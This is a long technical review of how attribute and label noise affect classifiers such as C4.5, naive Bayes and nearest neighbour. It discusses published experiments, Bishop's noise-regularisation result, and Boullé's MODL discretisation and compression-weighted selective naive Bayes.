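In 2004 Xingquan Zhu and Xindong Wu reached a different conclusion from Quinlan. They put noise in the training data, the test data or both. They worked mainly with C4.5, and Nettleton and colleagues mention some comparisons with the learning programs HCV, 1R and Prism. *Noise in Datasets* (Hasan and Chu, 2022) summarises their main finding as a linear fall in accuracy as attribute noise increases. *Classification Algorithm Sensitivity to Training Data with Non Representative Attribute Noise* (Mannino, Yang and Ryu, 2007) reports that Zhu and Wu also advised keeping the training data clean, regardless of the noise in the records the classifier will be used on.

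An attribute error also matters more when the attribute is closely related to the class. A decision tree chooses its splits by that relation, so noise in an irrelevant column has little effect, while noise in an informative one can change the tree. *Error Detection and Impact-Sensitive Instance Ranking in Noisy Datasets* (Zhu, 2004) uses this relation to rank rows for cleaning. Its method looks for suspicious values in each row, weights each suspect attribute by its information-gain ratio with the class, and ranks the rows by the sum of these weights, so that a person can start with the errors likely to matter most.

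Correcting the errors is harder. One approach, called polishing, predicts an attribute from the class and the other attributes and replaces values that disagree with the prediction. Yang, Wu and Zhu show in *Dealing with Predictive-but-Unpredictable Attributes in Noisy Data Sources* that this can fail when an attribute helps predict the class but is itself hard to predict. In a standard test problem, C4.5 predicts the class perfectly, but it correctly predicts one of the attributes that determine the class only 35% of the time. Similarly, apples may be green, yellow or red, so polishing would flag a red apple as an error if green ones were slightly more common. Their alternative flags a row only when it fits none of the rules learned from the whole table, so it would flag a black apple but not a red one.

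Mannino and colleagues tested the disagreement between Quinlan and the 2004 study with five learners: a decision tree, AdaBoost, a support vector machine, nearest neighbours and logistic regression. Their four datasets covered census incomes, company bankruptcies, survival after thoracic transplants and an artificial problem. They trained on 200 or 1,000 rows and made the noise levels in the training and test data differ by up to 25 percentage points. They cite error rates of up to 30% in credit records, so such errors are not rare in practice.

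Extra noise in the training table usually lowered the AUC on the census and transplant data, where the classifiers did reasonably well. Training on cleaner data than the test data usually made no significant difference, except on the transplant data. Cleaning the test records improved every classifier on the census and transplant data. On the other two datasets the results were mixed. The artificial problem was so hard that AUCs on clean data were only 0.53 to 0.59, leaving little room for noise to lower them.

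On the bankruptcy data, noisier training data sometimes improved the score. Only about 3% of those companies went bankrupt, so a training set of 200 contained about six bankruptcies, and chance could easily produce such results. Mannino and colleagues also estimated that the probability of at least one false positive across their many comparisons could be as high as 26.5%.

Mannino and colleagues conclude that matching the noise in training data to the noise in the field is probably not worth the money. Their experiments don't refute Quinlan, because they place the harm from clean training data in his work at field noise of 45% or more, and their own noise levels never went much above 31%. They were surprised that giving attributes different noise levels, or giving the most important attribute the highest level, made little difference. Their design may explain this. The highest level in a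 table was at most a quarter above the lowest, for example 25% against 20%, whereas in the two-measurement example one attribute was very noisy and the other was clean.

### When noise in training helps

Some researchers add noise to training data on purpose, which can improve a neural network's predictions on new data. Bishop (1995) explained why in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Tikhonov regularisation penalises the squared derivatives of a model, which favours smooth functions over jagged ones.

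Let y(x) be the model's output, t the target, and E half the average squared difference between them. Before each training step, add a fresh random error with mean zero and variance η² to every input. If the errors are small, the output changes by roughly the slope of y times the error, plus a smaller term that depends on the curvature of y. Squaring the difference and averaging over the random errors leaves two additions to E. The first is proportional to the squared slope. The second multiplies the curvature by the gap between output and target. At the minimum the output is almost equal to the average target for each x, so the second addition vanishes to this order. What remains is

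$$\tilde E = E + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\Big\langle \sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 \Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the data. Steep functions pay more, and the noise variance sets the price.

For a linear model the slopes are the weights, so noise of any size acts exactly like the usual penalty on squared weights. In the one-measurement example, with the classes coded as −1 and +1, a least-squares line has weight ½ on clean values and ⅓ with noise of variance 1. A squared-weight penalty of the same strength on clean data also gives ⅓. The lines with weights ½ and ⅓ cross zero at the same point, so the predicted classes do not change.

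Attribute errors in real tables can still do harm despite this result. Bishop's derivation assumes small errors, a large dataset, a flexible model and new random errors each time an example is used. A typing mistake in a loan file may change a value by a factor of ten, and it stays the same throughout training, so a flexible model can memorise it. With the log loss, which most classifiers of this kind use, the penalty is also no longer a standard Tikhonov one, because the squared slope is divided by y(1 − y).

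Even when the assumptions hold, adding noise is an indirect way to regularise. Bishop's *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) compares it with explicit penalties, early stopping and the choice of network architecture, and recommends explicit penalties for most practical uses. Larger noise can also reduce performance. Hasan and Chu added Gaussian noise with variances from 0.1 to 0.9 to the training images of three datasets, and their neural networks performed worse at both low and high variances.

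### Are wrong labels worse?

Hasan and Chu conclude that class noise is more dangerous than attribute noise. They trained a decision tree, naive Bayes, a support vector machine, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest on ten small datasets. They used AUC for eight datasets and the area under the precision-recall curve for the two most imbalanced, then averaged the scores over all ten. With 50% class noise, the averages fell to between 0.45 and 0.51. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 in the attributes, they were between 0.66 and 0.77.

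Whether wrong labels did more harm than wrong attribute values depends on the noise levels compared. For all five classifiers, attribute noise of variance 0.5 did more harm than 10% wrong labels and less than 20%. The decision tree, for example, scored 0.74 with 10% wrong labels, 0.69 with attribute noise and 0.66 with 20% wrong labels. The experiment does not show which of these is the fair comparison.

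The same noise variance can also distort some columns far more than others. Hasan and Chu don't mention rescaling the attributes before adding the noise. If they didn't, a variance of 0.5 would be very large for an attribute that runs from 0 to 1 and negligible for one measured in hundreds. They also report that naive Bayes and the random forest lost no performance on three of the datasets, including a wine chemistry dataset with one column that runs into the thousands.

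In Quinlan's experiment, a single wrong label did much more harm than a single wrong attribute value. A 5% noise level in the labels changed about 14 of the 551 and led to an error of 2.6%. The same level in all attributes led to an error of 11.9%, but it changed about 540 values in the training data and as many again in the test data. Replacing every value of the most sensitive attribute at random led to an error of only 10.8%, whereas replacing every label led to 49.6%. The classifier can partly make up for a lost attribute by using the others, but it has no substitute for the labels.

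However, a table has many attributes and only one label column. At the 5% noise level, 63% of Quinlan's records contained at least one wrong attribute value, while only 2.5% of the labels were wrong. That is why noise in all attributes did more harm than label noise at every level up to 60%. If a bank's clerks make mistakes at the same rate in every field, its classifier may lose more accuracy to wrong attribute values than to wrong labels.

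The harm also depends on whether the wrong values are in the training data or the test data. Hasan and Chu corrupted only training data, where attribute noise does the least harm. Nettleton and colleagues tested four classifiers, whose average accuracy fell from 89% to 85% with 50% noise in the training attributes, to 75% with 50% noise in the test attributes, and to 56% when they flipped half of the majority class's labels.

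More training data can often make up for symmetric label noise, but if the attribute values of new applicants are noisy, the only remedy is to measure them more accurately.

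## Is naive Bayes the most robust of the simple classifiers?

The usual evidence that naive Bayes withstands noise better than other simple classifiers is a 2010 experiment by Nettleton and colleagues. They compared naive Bayes with the decision tree C4.5, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear support vector machine, and concluded that naive Bayes performed best overall and the support vector machine worst.

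They used six public datasets and generated a seventh themselves. Three of the public ones have three classes, and they turned each into three two-class problems, each setting one class against the other two. That made 13 datasets of 150 to 768 rows, with four to nine numeric attributes. They tested every learner in 11 settings. Nine combine 0, 10 or 50% noise in the training attributes with 0, 10 or 50% in the test attributes. The other two have clean attributes and 10% or 50% noise in the training labels. The table shows mean accuracy over the 13 datasets, in percent, for six of the settings and for the average of all 11.

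| Noise | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbour | C4.5 | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.1 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| 50% in training attributes | 88.1 | 82.3 | 86.3 | 84.8 |
| 50% in test attributes | 73.7 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 77.3 |
| 50% in both | 77.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| 10% in labels | 86.9 | 86.2 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| 50% in labels | 68.2 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 39.4 |
| average of all 11 settings | 82.8 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 79.3 |

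Naive Bayes lost 22 points at 50% label noise, while the others lost between 30 and 48. At 10% label noise, which is closer to the error rates people find in real tables, it lost 3.2 points, compared with only 0.2 for C4.5 and 0.6 for the support vector machine. With half the test attributes corrupted, naive Bayes tied with C4.5 for last place.

Nettleton and colleagues checked whether such differences could be due to chance with the Friedman test, which compares the learners' average ranks across datasets. At a threshold of 0.10, the ranks differed significantly in five of the 11 settings. Naive Bayes ranked first in three of the five, all with 50% noise in the training attributes. The support vector machine ranked first when only the test attributes were noisy, and nearest neighbour ranked first at 50% label noise, despite its lower mean accuracy. The ranks did not differ significantly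 at 10% label noise.

Even these results are weaker than they look. Nine of the 13 datasets come from three original problems, and two of those nine are mirror images of each other (a balance tipping left and one tipping right), so the test counts some evidence twice. If all the learners were equally good, eleven tests at a significance threshold of 0.10 would still produce about one false positive.

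### Flipping half of the majority class

The label noise in this experiment affected only the more common class, so it moved the cut-off, as any one-sided noise does. At a noise level of 50%, a case whose true probability of belonging to the common class is p has a probability of only p/2 of being labelled as that class, which never exceeds one half. A learner that estimated the noisy probabilities perfectly would therefore never have a reason to predict the common class.

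Always predicting the rarer class would be right about 30% of the time, averaged over the 13 datasets, and the support vector machine's 39.4% is not far above that. The classifier had learned roughly what the labels implied, rather than failing to learn from them.

Nearest neighbour did better because it copies the label of a single training example. Where the classes are well separated, it gets about half of the common class right and nearly all of the rarer one, so its geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two accuracies) should be about √(0.5 × 1), or 71%. It scored between 62% and 71% on the thyroid, iris and breast cancer data. It ranked first at this noise level largely by assigning effectively random labels to the common class.

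Naive Bayes scored 96% on the breast cancer data by the same measure, and about 91% on two of the three thyroid sets. This is probably because the version in this experiment fitted one bell curve to each attribute in each class. Suppose the common class has mean 0 and the rarer class mean 4, both with variance 1, and the common class is twice as frequent. After half of the common labels flip, the records still labelled "common" are a pure sample of that class, so their curve is correct. The records labelled "rare" are an equal mixture of both classes, to which naive Bayes fits one broad curve with mean 2 and variance 5. This curve is too low near 0, so naive Bayes predicts the common class for values between −1.7 and 0.7. It classifies 73% of the common class correctly and almost all of the rarer one.

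With one such attribute, the odds at the centre of the common class are only 1.7 to 1 in its favour, but with three they are 19 to 1. So naive Bayes may have done well because its curves fitted the noisy table badly. If so, it should do poorly where classes don't form compact clusters, and it did on the balance data, whose 625 records cover every combination of four attributes with five values each. It scored 44% and 50% on the two mirror-image problems, against 65% and 67% for nearest neighbour. Over all 13 datasets, naive Bayes had the higher geometric mean on seven and nearest neighbour on six.

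One-way label flips can raise a classifier's score. Relabelling some examples of the common class as the rarer class makes the rarer class more frequent in the training data, which helps a classifier that had rarely or never predicted it. On the liver disorder data, the support vector machine's geometric mean rose from 0 with clean labels to 52% with 10% label noise. Its average over all datasets rose from 61% to 66%.

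Nearest neighbour has the best average geometric mean over the 11 settings, at 69.9%, against 68.3% for naive Bayes, 67.1% for C4.5 and 48.8% for the support vector machine. But naive Bayes has the best average rank, 1.99 against 2.39 for nearest neighbour. The classifiers differ significantly by the Friedman test in only three settings, and at the stricter, more usual threshold of 0.05 they do so only with 50% label noise.

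Symmetric noise at 50% would have reduced every learner to guessing, so the wide gaps at the bottom of the accuracy table reflect extreme one-sided noise and provide little evidence about symmetric noise.

Small datasets may also have contributed to C4.5's collapse in the 2010 experiment, where the largest had 768 rows. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) reports that trees tolerate wrong labels better as the training set grows. On one problem with 40,000 examples, a decision tree and a random forest were as accurate with 30% label noise as with none.

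### Few quantities, each from many records

There is still good reason to expect naive Bayes to be steady, because it estimates few numbers from many records. With two classes and d numeric attributes, the Gaussian version estimates only 4d + 1 numbers: a mean and a variance for each attribute in each class, and the share of one class. For the breast cancer data, that is 37 numbers from 699 records. Moving one record from one class to the other changes any mean by less than half a percent of the attribute's range. In nearest neighbour, the same change reverses every prediction that depends on that record. C4.5, as Nettleton and colleagues configured it, could create a leaf for only two records.

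They gave a similar reason in advance, and expected naive Bayes and C4.5 to be less sensitive to noise than the two methods that depend on individual records. The results supported this expectation for naive Bayes but not for C4.5, which lost more accuracy than nearest neighbour at 50% label noise.

Naive Bayes's advantage depends on having many records for each quantity it estimates. In *Improved Naïve Bayes with Mislabeled Data*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) simulated datasets with five equally common classes and 500 yes/no attributes, so the classifier had to estimate 2,500 probabilities. The attributes were independent within each class, as naive Bayes assumes. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

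| Share of labels that are wrong | 400 training records | 800 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 5–15% | 84.3 | 91.8 | 94.7 |
| 15–25% | 78.7 | 89.2 | 94.2 |
| 25–35% | 73.8 | 85.3 | 93.3 |
| 35–45% | 66.0 | 75.9 | 90.9 |

With 4,000 records, naive Bayes kept 96% of its clean accuracy at the highest noise level, but with 400 it kept only 75%. With 400 records, it estimates each probability from about 80 examples of the class, so each estimate has a random error of about five percentage points even before any labels are flipped.

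Zeng and colleagues also tested a corrected version that treats every true label as unknown. It starts with rough values for the attribute probabilities and the flip rates. From these it calculates how likely each record is to belong to each class, re-estimates the probabilities with those likelihoods as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. At the highest noise level it scored 83.2% with 400 records and 95.0% with 4,000, which is almost the same as naive Bayes on 4,000 clean labels. The correction can therefore recover some of the accuracy that naive Bayes loses to wrong labels from the same table, at least when the attributes really are independent.

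### Wrong labels can reverse a prediction

Zeng and colleagues also argue that label noise should do naive Bayes little harm when every class has the same flip rate and the same size. Their proof covers a single attribute. If a "yes" is more common in class 1 than in class 0, it remains more common among the records labelled 1, because noise shrinks the difference without changing its sign. That is correct, but naive Bayes adds up the evidence from many attributes, and noise can change the sign of the total even if it doesn't change the sign of any attribute's contribution.

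Suppose there are two equally common classes and six yes/no attributes, independent within each class. One strong attribute is "yes" for 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 0, and five weak ones are each "yes" for 60% of class 1 and 40% of class 0. A new record has "yes" on the strong attribute and "no" on all the weak ones. Naive Bayes compares the log odds favouring each class. If 20% of the training labels are flipped, the strong attribute is "yes" for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the records labelled 1, and each weak attribute is "yes" for 56%.

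| Training labels | Strong attribute, for class 1 | Five weak attributes, for class 0 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 | 5 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 2.03 | class 1 |
| 20% flipped | ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 | 5 × ln(0.56/0.44) = 1.21 | class 0 |

Class 1 is the correct prediction because its true probability is 54%. Symmetric noise reduces this to 52.5% in the recorded labels, so a learner that estimated the noisy probability correctly would still predict class 1. Naive Bayes estimates 46%, and more data won't change that.

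The prediction reverses because noise shrinks the weights unequally. It multiplies a weak attribute's weight by roughly 1 − 2ρ, here 0.6, but cuts the strong attribute's weight to less than half its noise-free value. No attribute can have a weight above ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 1.39 at ρ = 0.2, because even a perfect attribute would disagree with a fifth of the labels. Six of the weak attributes have a combined weight of 1.45, enough to outweigh a perfect one.

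In this example the error rises slightly, from 10.0% to 10.14%, because only 1.7% of records have all five weak attributes opposing the strong one, and these are close calls anyway. The increase is larger when one attribute is nearly decisive, as in the earlier four-attribute example. Selecting or weighting the attributes changes these sums, but plain naive Bayes does neither.

Linear discriminant analysis avoids this error when the classes are equally common, a result Cannings and colleagues trace to Lachenbruch in 1966. It estimates how attributes vary together as well as individually, so it accounts for the dependence that wrong labels create, and noise shrinks all its weights by the same factor. In the six-attribute example, the strong attribute gets about 2.1 times the combined weight of the five weak ones, both before and after the flips.

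### What each kind of noise does to independence

Elkan states in *Naive Bayesian Learning* that no method does better than naive Bayes when the attributes are independent within each class. Label noise breaks that independence. Among the records labelled 1 in the example, four fifths truly belong to class 1 and one fifth to class 0. The strong attribute and any one weak attribute are both "yes" in 44% of these records, but if they were independent the figure would be 0.74 × 0.56, or 41%. A "yes" on one attribute makes it more likely that the label is right, and therefore that the other attribute is "yes" too.

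In *Efficient Learning of Naive Bayes Classifiers Under Class-Conditional Classification Noise*, Denis, Magnan and Ralaivola (2006) describe how label noise turns each class from a product of separate attribute distributions into a mixture of such products. They derive formulas that recover the original distributions from the noisy data, including when the two classes have different flip rates.

Naive Bayes assumes that attributes are independent within each class. Attribute noise preserves this independence if errors occur separately in each column and regardless of class. Each noisy value then depends only on the true value in the same column, so if the true values are independent within the class, the noisy ones are too.

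In the six-attribute example, suppose the labels are correct but 20% of each attribute's values are flipped, in both the training table and new records. The strong attribute is again "yes" for 74% of class 1 and each weak one for 56%. Naive Bayes learns the same numbers as with flipped labels and again predicts class 0 for a record with "yes" on the strong attribute and "no" on the others. That prediction was wrong with flipped labels, but here it is right, because the record's own values are unreliable and the strong attribute should count for less. It would be wrong if the new records were clean.

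Naive Bayes has a sound theoretical defence against attribute noise when training data and new cases are equally noisy, and a much weaker one against label noise. Label noise also weakens the explanation by Ghosh and colleagues, which assumes that naive Bayes comes close to the best possible classifier, because wrong labels make that approximation worse.

Errors in separate columns are not always independent either. A clerk who types a row one column out of place spoils several values at once, and sensors on the same power supply fail together. Naive Bayes would then count one fault as several pieces of evidence.

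### Other comparisons that include naive Bayes

Qi and colleagues corrupted five public datasets, from 150 to 48,842 rows, by deleting values, adding values that break a rule of the table (such as one student number with two names), and adding values that conflict with another row about the same person. They did not flip labels. Error rates ran from 10% to 50%. Their measure of sensitivity adds up every change in a classifier's score from one error rate to the next. The table shows this sensitivity for the F-measure, which combines the share of a class's records that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct. Lower numbers mean a steadier classifier.

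| Classifier | Missing values | Inconsistent values | Conflicting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 17.5 | 20.9 | 9.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 26.4 | 35.5 | 20.3 |
| Decision tree | 26.6 | 38.3 | 16.5 |
| Random forest | 29.4 | 40.7 | 27.5 |
| Logistic regression | 30.7 | 38.8 | 25.6 |
| Bayesian network | 35.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |

Naive Bayes ranks second, third and fourth of six classifiers, and nearest neighbours rank first each time. A second measure is the highest error rate at which a classifier stays within ten points of its score on clean data. For naive Bayes this averaged 24% for missing values, 12% for inconsistent ones and 40% for conflicting ones, which again puts it in the middle, or near the bottom for inconsistent values.

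The sensitivity measure is flawed because it counts rises in precision as well as falls. On the iris data, the decision tree's precision first rose from 78% to 84% as values went missing, then fell to 59%. Its sensitivity was 31 points, although it had lost only 20. A classifier that always predicted the same class would appear perfectly steady. The rankings therefore reflect fluctuation more than lost accuracy.

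*The Impact of Data Noise on a Naive Bayes Classifier* (Stribos, 2021), a student paper from the University of Twente, is more favourable to naive Bayes. It compared naive Bayes with a random forest on three two-class problems: poisonous mushrooms, good and bad wines, and spam. Noise ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, with ten repetitions at each level. Random values in the training attributes hardly affected naive Bayes until about 80% of the values were noise on the wine data, and an even larger share on the other two. As the independence argument suggests, replacing values at random weakens every attribute without making them depend on each other, so the sum of their contributions usually keeps its sign if there is enough data to detect the remaining signal. Noise in the test attributes lowered accuracy gradually from the start.

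Up to about 30% noise, wrong labels reduced accuracy about as much as noisy training attributes did. Beyond that, label noise reduced accuracy faster, to around 50% when half of the labels were wrong. With every label flipped, naive Bayes was wrong about as often as it had been right on the clean data.

The random forest lost accuracy sooner than naive Bayes, but it started higher on the mushroom and wine data, where naive Bayes overtook it only when 50 to 60% of the training values were noise. Stribos points out that data this noisy hardly exist in practice and recommends the random forest for everything except text, where naive Bayes was slightly better from the start. The comparison covers only one configuration of each method, an untuned forest and the basic naive Bayes formula.

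## How do regularisation and averaging work in a selective naive Bayes classifier?

Plain naive Bayes gives every attribute a weight of 1, even if the attribute is nearly useless or duplicates another. *Compression-Based Averaging of Selective Naive Bayes Classifiers* (Boullé, 2007) replaces these fixed weights with weights learned from the data. The method, which became the core of Khiops, cuts each attribute into intervals, searches for good subsets of attributes, and averages the classifiers built on the subsets it has tried into a single classifier.

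The cutting and the search are regularised in the same way. Among many candidate models, the method chooses the most probable one given the data. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to P(model) × P(data | model). Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of two penalties, −log P(model) for complexity and −log P(data | model) for poor fit, and the best model has the lowest total. With natural logarithms, the penalties are measured in nats. A model that is one of 100 equally likely alternatives has a complexity penalty of log 100, or 4.6 nats, so it must make the recorded classes at least 100 times as probable to offset that penalty.

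### Cutting an attribute into intervals

To handle numeric attributes, Boullé (2006), in *MODL*, sorts the training records by the attribute's value and looks for the best way to cut the sorted list into intervals. Naive Bayes then needs only the number of records of each class in each interval. For n records, J classes and I intervals, where interval i holds nᵢ records and nᵢⱼ of them belong to class j, the cost is

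$$\log n + \log\binom{n+I-1}{I-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{I}\log\binom{n_i+J-1}{J-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{I}\log\frac{n_i!}{n_{i1}!\cdots n_{iJ}!}$$

The first three terms penalise the model for its number of intervals, their boundaries, and the mix of classes in each. At each of these stages, every option has the same prior probability. The last term penalises poor fit and is zero when every interval contains a single class.

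In a hypothetical set of 20 loans sorted by income, the ten poorest borrowers defaulted and the other ten repaid. Some labels are then made wrong, with the same number in each half, scattered among the correct ones.

| Wrong labels in each half | Cost of one interval (nats) | Cost of a cut in the middle (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 18.4 |

With two wrong labels in each half, the cut adds more nats than it removes, so income remains a single interval. An attribute with only one interval has the same probability in every class, so the classifier drops income, even though it perfectly predicts the true default labels. With 40 loans and the same 20% of wrong labels, the total is 30.5 nats with the cut and 33.1 without it, so income is split again.

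The method uses only the order of the values, which protects it against some attribute noise. The extra zero in loan E only moves that loan to the top of the list.

Boullé tested MODL against two kinds of artificial noise. In the first test, the attribute had no relation to the class, so any cut was a mistake. MODL cut the attribute in about 1% of tables with 100 records, and this rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of records. In the second test, the class alternated 100 times along the range of the attribute. MODL needed about 700 records to find all 100 intervals, or about 1,000 when 10% of the labels were wrong. MDLPC, an older method that also balances fit against complexity, needed at least 2,000 records with clean labels, or about 7,000 with noisy ones. Several other methods kept adding intervals to fit the wrong labels.

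This caution makes the method miss real patterns in small datasets. On one attribute of a wine dataset with 178 records, MODL's intervals predicted the class with 57% accuracy, compared with 66% for a less cautious method, although both figures varied by seven to ten points between test samples.

### Choosing the attributes

Plain naive Bayes can hardly overfit, because it does not choose among models. Selecting attributes introduces that risk, since K attributes have 2ᴷ subsets and some will fit the training labels well by chance. Boullé therefore penalises the size of the subset. For a subset m with Kₘ attributes and N training records, the cost is

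$$\log(K+1) + \log\binom{K+K_m-1}{K_m} - \sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_m(y_n \mid x_n)$$

The first term treats every subset size from 0 to K as equally likely, and the second penalises the choice of one subset of that size. The last term measures how poorly the classifier fits the data, based on the probability it gives to each recorded class yₙ. The second term counts combinations with repetition because the ordinary count of subsets shrinks once Kₘ passes K/2, which would favour adding useless attributes to a large subset. With K = 100, the first attribute adds 4.6 nats to the second term, the second attribute 3.9, the tenth 2.4 and the last 0.7.

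Trying every subset is impractical beyond about 20 attributes, so the search goes through the attributes in random order and adds each one that lowers the total cost. It then goes through them again and drops each one whose removal lowers the cost. It repeats this procedure with several random orders.

The cost of fit also discourages selecting duplicate attributes. Suppose two classes are equally common and a yes/no attribute indicates the right one 90% of the time. With this attribute alone, the average cost of fit is 0.33 nats per record, against 0.69 with no attributes. If naive Bayes also uses an exact copy of the attribute, it becomes 98.8% certain of predictions that are still right only 90% of the time, and the average cost rises to 0.45.

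Label noise increases the number of records needed before a useful attribute is accepted. Suppose two classes are equally common and a weak attribute is "yes" for 60% of one class and 40% of the other. The attribute reduces log loss by 0.020 nats per record. Selecting it as the first of 100 attributes carries a penalty of 4.6 nats, which the reduction offsets after about 230 records. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the shares become 56% and 44%, the reduction falls to 0.0072 nats per record, and the attribute needs about 640 records. The number of records needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the proportion of labels flipped, or 2.8 in this example.

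By chance, a useless attribute saves about half a nat in total on average, whatever the table size or flip rate, and only about one in 400 saves more than 4.6 nats. Symmetric noise therefore doesn't make the method select more useless attributes, but the method needs more records to select useful ones. In a table of 400 records, the weak attribute would be selected with clean labels but not with 20% flips.

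For a numeric attribute, dividing the values into intervals is the stricter test. By the MODL formula, an attribute with the same 60:40 strength, split at its median, needs about 400 clean records to justify the cut, or about 1,400 with 20% flips.

In both cases, the classifier recovers the lost signal when it has more data. Boullé (2009), in *A Parameter-Free Classification Method for Large Scale Learning*, trained the classifier on growing samples of an artificial dataset with 500 attributes. The classifier used 6 attributes with 100 records and about 350 with 400,000, and its AUC rose with the number of attributes used.

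### From many subsets to one weight per attribute

The best subset may be only slightly better than many others, which is a reason to average them. Boullé averages the logarithms of their probabilities. In naive Bayes, the log score of a class is a sum with one term per attribute, and a subset either includes a term or leaves it out. The average of many such sums is again a sum over the attributes, in which each term is multiplied by the share of the total model weight held by the subsets that include the attribute:

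$$b_k = \frac{\sum_m a_{mk}\,P(M_m \mid D)}{\sum_m P(M_m \mid D)}$$

Here aₘₖ is 1 if subset m includes attribute k and 0 otherwise, and P(Mₘ | D) is the probability of the subset given the data D. The average of thousands of classifiers is therefore a single naive Bayes classifier with a weight between 0 and 1 for each attribute, and it is as quick to apply as plain naive Bayes.

Bayesian model averaging weights each attribute subset by its posterior probability, and in practice one subset gets nearly all the weight. Leaving the prior aside, the ratio of two subsets' probabilities is e^(N·d), where N is the number of records and d is the difference between the subsets' average log loss per record. With 5,000 records and a difference of 0.01 nats, the better subset is e⁵⁰ times as probable. Symmetric label noise shrinks d, but the exponent still grows with N.

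Bayesian averaging can put almost all the weight on the attributes in the single most probable subset. Boullé evaluated all 524,288 subsets of the 19 informative attributes in a standard test problem with three classes of noisy waves. The most probable subset had eight attributes and was 10¹⁰³³ times as probable as the empty one and about 4,000 times as probable as the tenth best. Bayesian averaging gave those eight attributes weights of 0.99 or 1, one other attribute 0.15, and the rest almost zero.

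Bayesian averaging is optimal in theory if one of the models is true. For a selective naive Bayes classifier, this requires a subset of attributes that are independent within each class, which real tables rarely have. Without one, the weights concentrate on the best of the wrong models, and the average loses the information in the attributes that model leaves out.

Wu and Sanner (2015) ran into the same problem in *Bayesian Model Averaging Naive Bayes (BMA-NB)*, which averages over all 2ᴷ attribute subsets exactly, in about the time it takes to train on all K attributes once. Because the evidence grows with N, they made the penalty grow with it too, as Γ^(N+1), and chose Γ by cross-validation from values between 0.5 and 1.5. An attribute then counts only if it provides more than about log Γ nats of information per record, however large the table is. With Γ = 1.1, the threshold is 0.095 nats.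 An attribute that is "yes" for 75% of one class and 25% of the other provides 0.131 nats with clean labels and 0.046 with 20% of labels flipped, so label noise would exclude it at this setting. Cross-validation might choose a lower Γ on the noisy table, but Wu and Sanner's experiments on 19 public datasets did not include added noise.

### Compression weights

Boullé's remedy is to weight each subset by how much it compresses the class labels. Let L(m) be the total cost of subset m, and L(∅) the cost of the empty subset, which predicts every class at its overall frequency. The compression coefficient is

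$$c_m = 1 - \frac{L(m)}{L(\varnothing)}$$

The coefficient cₘ is 0 for the empty subset and approaches 1 when the classifier predicts every label with certainty. The method ignores subsets with negative coefficients and uses cₘ in place of P(Mₘ | D) in the formula for the attribute weights.

Suppose the empty subset of attributes has a description length of 3,800 nats and two other subsets have lengths of 3,000 and 3,010. Bayesian averaging gives the 3,000-nat subset about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of the 3,010-nat subset. Compression averaging treats them almost equally, because their compression coefficients are 0.211 and 0.208. Boullé calls this method a heuristic, and its justification is mostly empirical. In the wave example, all 19 attributes received weights near 0.5, and the resulting classifier beat all the other versions on accuracy, AUC and the quality of its probabilities.

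Boullé compared the versions by ten-fold cross-validation on 30 standard datasets and on 10 from machine-learning competitions, some with up to 100,000 attributes. In the table, "compression" is the share of the uncertainty about the class that the classifier's probabilities remove on test data. A negative value means the probabilities are worse than predicting the class frequencies.

| Version | Accuracy, 30 datasets | AUC | Compression | Accuracy, 10 datasets | AUC | Compression |
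|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes | 81.4% | 0.913 | 0.48 | 84.1% | 0.846 | −0.32 |
| Best single subset | 81.3% | 0.913 | 0.55 | 86.5% | 0.863 | 0.43 |
| Bayesian averaging | 81.7% | 0.916 | 0.56 | 87.2% | 0.882 | 0.45 |
| Compression averaging | 82.4% | 0.920 | 0.58 | 88.3% | 0.904 | 0.51 |

All four versions use the MODL intervals. On the standard datasets, the penalty alone improved the classifier's probabilities but not its accuracy. Better probabilities matter when, for example, a bank lends only if the chance of repayment is above some threshold. Compression averaging was significantly more accurate than Bayesian averaging on 12 of the 40 datasets and significantly less accurate on 2. These comparisons used a t-test on the ten folds, which Dietterich warned is biased towards finding differences.

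The same classifier came seventh of 28 in a 2006 prediction competition, with an average balanced error of 13%, against 11% for the top five. It did worst on problems in which no subset of attributes is close to independent. In one, the task was to tell from the pixels of an image whether a handwritten number was odd or even, and its error was 13%, against 3% for the best entry. Adding thousands of new attributes, each the sum of two or three randomly chosen pixels, reduced the error to 7%. Across the five problems, Boullé added up to 100,000 such attributes, and they never made the results worse, so the method copes well with useless and redundant attributes, which is different from coping with wrong values in useful ones.

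### Fitting the weights directly

Compression averaging gives nearly every attribute a weight above zero, because nearly every attribute appears in some subset along the search. With 10,000 attributes, the classifier is slow to apply and hard to explain. In *Fractional Naive Bayes (FNB)*, Hue and Boullé (2024) dropped the averaging and searched for the weights directly.

The search still adds and removes attributes in random order, but it now changes their weights in fractional steps, first of ½, then ¼, then ⅛, down to about 1/N. It keeps each change that lowers the total cost. The penalty for attribute k is roughly its own cost Bₖ times its weight to the power p. Bₖ is larger for attributes with many intervals or a complicated construction. An exponent slightly below 1 favours zero weights. With p = 1, giving two identical attributes half a weight each incurs the same penalty as giving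 one of them full weight. With p = 0.95, splitting the weight raises the penalty by 3.5%, so the search tends to keep only one.

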